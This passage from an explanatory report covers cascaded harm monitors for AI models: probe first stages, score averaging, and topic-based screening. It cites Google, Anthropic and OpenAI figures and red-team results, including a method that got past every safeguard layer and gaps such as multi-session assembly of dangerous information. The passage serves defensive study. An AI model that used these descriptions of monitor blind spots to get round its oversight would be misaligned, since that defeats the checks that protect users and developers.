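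If the probe misses a class of hazard, lowering the probe's threshold sends more of that class to the language model, but it also sends about as large a share of the harmless traffic, so the cascade saves almost nothing. Such a class needs its own first-stage monitor. Random audits of low-scoring requests can reveal that the probe misses the class, but they block few of the harmful requests.

### Google's cascade for cyber-attacks

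Kramár and colleagues built cascades from their selected probe and several Gemini models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash. This error was lower than that of either monitor alone. Sending more cases raised the error, presumably because Flash then overrode the probe on cases the probe had classified correctly.

The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. This figure probably comes from a setting that sends fewer than 8% of requests to Flash, since sending 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all, assuming they are of average length.

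A more expensive second stage was not necessarily better. Flash outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. The saving in compute is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars for most settings overlapped and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data, which tends to overstate the performance of the best threshold.

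### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the cost of monitoring its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared four systems by having paid testers try to get past each one, and counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

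| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

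A reply can look harmless when read without the request, so the researchers first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads both, which took 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it that used about a third as much compute and sent only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Screening all traffic with the smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's compute.

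Using a probe for screening removes almost all of that overhead, leaving mainly the second stage's share, about 6.4 of the 27.8. The probe also sent on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces this to about 3.5, matching the published result.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this one never refuses a request on the probe's score alone. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 attack attempts, the larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's.

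Averaging worked better here than for most of Karne's pairs. Anthropic's probe and classifier were both good at the same narrow task, whereas Karne combined general monitors of very unequal quality. The gain Anthropic measured from combining monitors may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each pair's weights using the test data.

The evidence is strong for the saving but weaker for the claim that the final system is the hardest to defeat. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the oldest one, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The final system also refused slightly more production traffic than the two before it. None of these results shows how well the cascade would detect fraud or self-harm, which it was not built to find.

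### Topic as the first proxy

The first stage of a cascade can check only the topic and leave a later stage to assess harm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a cascade that monitors for biological weapons risks, in which the first monitor checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model checks whether it falls into a dangerous category, such as help with modifying or spreading a pathogen. The cascade covers users' messages, calls to external tools and GPT-5's replies.

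Topic is a reasonable proxy for this hazard because nearly all useful help with biological weapons involves biology. It also catches some requests that a proxy based on explicit wording would miss, since a mildly worded request about growing a virus is still about biology. However, it sends a great deal of harmless biology to the second stage, so topic works best for subjects that make up a small part of the traffic.

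| Monitor | What it must identify | Recall | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biological content, on deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About a quarter of the topic classifier's flags were wrong, but a wrong flag at that stage only uses some extra compute. A wrong flag from the reasoning model can block a legitimate answer, and OpenAI accepted more of these errors to catch more dangerous content.

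The product of the two recall figures, 80%, is not a good estimate of the cascade's recall. The topic classifier's 96% covers all biology conversations, most of them harmless, and someone seeking a weapon has more reason to hide the subject. But the reasoning model's test set included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the model's recall on ordinary attempts may be higher. OpenAI took both results from tests of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat the tests for GPT-5.

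Tests by outside experts give some idea of how the layers work together. Nineteen testers with biology doctorates submitted 46 possible ways around the model's safeguards. OpenAI judged that three contained information practically useful for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. But the UK AI Security Institute found one method that got past every layer, and OpenAI said it was fixing this.

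### Hazards that no cheap proxy covers

Some hazard classes will have low recall in every row of the selection table that fits the budget. One option is to fund a dedicated test. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to place the model at its critical level for cyber risk. A general capability score could not have shown this ability directly.

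A dedicated test before release does not show what a model does in use, so some hazards also need a compute-intensive monitor on live traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for misconduct takes significant compute.

A developer can also restrict who gets detailed answers. When the same answer could help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker, the text of the request may not show which one is asking. For GPT-5, OpenAI planned to give vetted life-science customers detailed answers on such topics, while still blocking requests for help with weapons. Other users would get only general answers. This means judging the customer instead of each request, so it depends on how well OpenAI vets customers and how well those customers protect their accounts.

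If neither option is practical, the developer can at least disclose the gap publicly. OpenAI's GPT-5 card acknowledges that someone might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions and combine them into something dangerous. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices had gained little from the model in a test of its safeguards.

A published report of a gap in a proxy's coverage is most useful when it includes the hazard class and the measured recall, or a note that nobody has measured it. A hospital that buys a chatbot with a harm monitor could then learn that the monitor does not check drug doses, and have a pharmacist check them.
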